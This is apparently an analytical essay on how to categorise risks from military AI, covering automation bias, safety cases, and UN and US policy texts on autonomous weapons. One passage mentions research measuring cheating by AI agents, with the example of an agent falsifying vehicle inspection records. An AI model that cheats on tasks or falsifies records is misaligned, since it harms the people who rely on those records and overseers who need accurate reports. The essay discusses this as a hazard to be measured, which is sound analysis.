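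Two systems that each work as intended can also produce a bad result together. In the US stock-market crash of May 2010, trading programs interacted at high speed and prices plunged within minutes. Testing each program alone wouldn't have revealed the danger. Patrol drones from two rival states could escalate a confrontation in a similar way, each moving closer in response to the other.

Some objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on how well they work. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine can't understand what it means to kill someone and so treats people as interchangeable. Others worry that nobody will be accountable, since a weapon can't be punished and its programmers didn't choose the attack. The US Department of Defense replies that the law binds the person who uses the weapon. Critics ask who counts as the user, which matters in the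 Tornado case because the crew that shot down the aircraft relied on missile criteria that other people had written.

Hoffmann's integration harm fits the explanation of Minab in which Maven worked as intended but the pace of planning left too little time for checking. "Harm by design" is less useful to an army. Hoffmann puts targeting systems and autonomous weapons in this category because their developers and users both intend them to cause harm, which may be lawful. A planned strike on a missile launcher and a mistaken strike on a school could both involve such a system, so an investigator would need another mechanism to tell them apart.

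### Is operator error just bad design?

Some engineers would drop the third category, human–machine interaction. They argue that designers must allow for how people actually behave, even when they don't follow the manual. People who supervise reliable automation predictably stop paying attention. If that lapse leads to an accident, the system is, in their view, badly designed, and a design fault is a safety risk.

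Leveson's approach supports much of this argument. She treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, including its operators and managers, and looks for the conditions that made a mistaken action seem reasonable at the time. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 is narrower. It covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, and it requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on automated steering.

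Accidents involving such cars are good evidence for the objection. Hoffmann reports that the US road-safety regulator found many cases in which the automation handed control back less than a second before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in a second. Training can't give a driver enough time to prevent that kind of crash. The regulator concluded that manufacturers' design choices were at least partly responsible for drivers' complacency.

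The weak step is the claim that every foreseeable lapse is the designer's fault. In another of Hoffmann's cases, voice-recognition software checked recordings of an English test for immigrants to Britain. It was supposed to catch people who had sat the test for several candidates. Over three years it flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. A better display might have helped each reviewer, but somebody also needed to look at the total and ask whether almost everyone could have cheated.

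Sometimes people follow a system because of outside pressure, which its developer can't remove by redesigning the software. NarxCare, an American program, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company says the score should inform doctors, not decide for them. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the score, and some patients who need the drugs struggle to get them.

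Leveson could reply that the law, the doctor and the program all belong to one system. Treating them as one system is a sound way to investigate an accident, but an organisation still has to divide up the work of preventing the next one. ISO 21448 can largely omit training because it is written for manufacturers. An army buys the weapon, writes the doctrine and trains the crew, so it is responsible for all of these faults.

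Merging the categories may also mean that operators get less attention. The TAID Working Group's guideline, which puts human error under safety, covers operators only briefly. The objection gives investigators a good reason to look for a design fault before they blame an operator, but an army would still need to test its crews as well as its machines.

### What "safety" has come to mean

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the way AI companies use the word "safety". They use the engineers' definition, which is freedom from risk that society won't tolerate. AI companies often mean something else, such as whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities. A defence official who hears that a model has passed its "safety" tests may therefore assume it has met the standards for a weapon or an aircraft.

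"Safety case" is another borrowed term that causes the same confusion. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have applied the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it must be.

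Engineers often state the required reliability as a safety integrity level. At level 1, a protective system may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At level 4, the most demanding, the range is 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Supporting a level 4 claim by testing alone would take about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure. A high score on a general test of a model's knowledge or puzzle-solving is not evidence of such reliability.

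The criticism applies only partly to Puscas, whose safety category consists mostly of malfunctions that an engineer would recognise. But the category doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and it compares a system with what it is supposed to do. A recogniser that meets its specification by being right 95 per cent of the time may be good enough for sorting photographs that an analyst will check, but far too inaccurate for a weapon that fires without a check. It hasn't malfunctioned in either case. Janjeva and colleagues make a similar comparison between an advertiser, who loses little by showing the wrong advertisement, and a public agency, whose error could deny someone social care.

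Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss concerns about a model's intentions as speculative. Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute have measured cheating by agents, and an agent that falsified vehicle inspection records would meet any engineer's definition of a hazard. The demand for context still applies, since an army would need measurements of cheating on its own tasks.

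Replacing "safety" with "security" would not remove the confusion, since "security" is no clearer. Lin and colleagues note that people sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, but it still studies cheating by models, which Puscas's scheme would class as a safety risk. Governments could avoid much of the misunderstanding by stating what a system is for, where it will operate and what failure rate they will accept.

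### Should the type of system come first?

Military AI may be too broad a subject for any single set of categories. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues that debates should deal with one type of system at a time. Facial recognition may work worse for some ethnic groups, while software that analyses intercepted calls may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Officers who use software that recommends targets can be tempted to leave decisions about killing to a machine. A drone with "last mile" autonomy can finish an attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator, so the main question is whether it will hit the right target.

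Repair software that predicts aircraft faults may underestimate the deadliest ones, because data may be lost in crashes and the software is then trained mainly on aircraft that survived. A general rule about bias or human control would probably not cover this specific weakness.

Looking at one system also makes it easier to question a manufacturer's claims. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses software trained on more than 800,000 images. *Stop Saying "AI"* equates these to just over nine hours of film at 24 images a second, and expresses doubt that this is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen photographs vary more than successive film frames, but it rightly raises the question of how varied the training images were.

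The argument shows that the type of system matters, but not that it should replace categories based on cause. Very different systems can fail for similar reasons:

| System | Safety risk | Security risk | Human–machine interaction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Last-mile drone** | It mistakes a tractor for a tank | The enemy sets out decoys | An operator trusts it to avoid civilian traffic that it can't recognise |
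| **Target-recommendation software** | It ranks an innocent person highly because of misleading phone records | An informant plants false records | An officer approves the list without checking it |
| **Repair-prediction software** | It misses a fault that destroyed earlier aircraft and their data | A saboteur alters the sensor logs | Mechanics skip an inspection because it predicts no fault |

The officer in charge of repair software needs the whole bottom row. A security team would look down the third column, where the same safeguard against tampering could protect both intelligence records and sensor logs.

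Types are also hard to keep separate. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines image recognition, language processing and automatic alerts. *Stop Saying "AI"* acknowledges such overlaps. It leaves aside where and how people use each system, although it accepts that this usually matters more than the system itself in judging whether a use is permissible. Morgan and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon, which is riskier in a town than on the open ocean because a town has many more civilians it could mistake for targets.

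### What states have put in writing

Governments have written parts of all three categories into international texts, but they give some risks much more attention than others. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that isn't legally binding, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the text, whose provision that states should "minimize unintended bias and accidents" covers much of the safety category.

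The declaration gives less space to security. It calls for testing of the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI, but none of its provisions deals specifically with poisoned data or deceived sensors. A separate provision, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, covers human–machine interaction. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and can't do, and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

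A UN group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Under its May 2025 draft, states were to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That wording was provisional, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December version, includes the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group's work also covers security, since under the guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019, they should consider protection against hacking and false data when they develop such weapons.

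During one week-long session in 2026, the number of states in favour of negotiating an agreement based on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the campaign group WILPF. A review conference in November was to decide what to do next. Russia and the United States, which Morgan and colleagues recorded as opponents of a new treaty in 2018, still opposed binding rules in March 2026.

Other UN work covers military AI more broadly. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on it, and Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote UNIDIR's contribution. The Secretary-General's 2025 report compiles states' views but doesn't bind them. The texts from the international summits on responsible military AI, most recently held in A Coruña in February 2026, aren't legally binding either.

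The declaration's training provision and the UN group's May 2025 clause both mention automation bias but not under-reliance. Slattery and colleagues also include a heading for over-reliance among their 24 types of risk, but none for under-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest a reason, citing research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results were equally bad. An officer who ignores a correct missile warning may therefore attract less criticism than one who fires at a friendly aircraft.

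The omission matters because training against one error can increase the other. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more about AI were more likely to distrust its advice excessively, which made their decisions less accurate. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment had more encouraging results for better-informed users. A state could satisfy the wording on automation bias by making its operators more suspicious, without checking how many correct warnings they now reject.

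The UN draft also covers only autonomous weapons. The Maven Smart System falls outside it when an officer decides whether to strike, although that officer can still trust the system's recommendation too much or too little.
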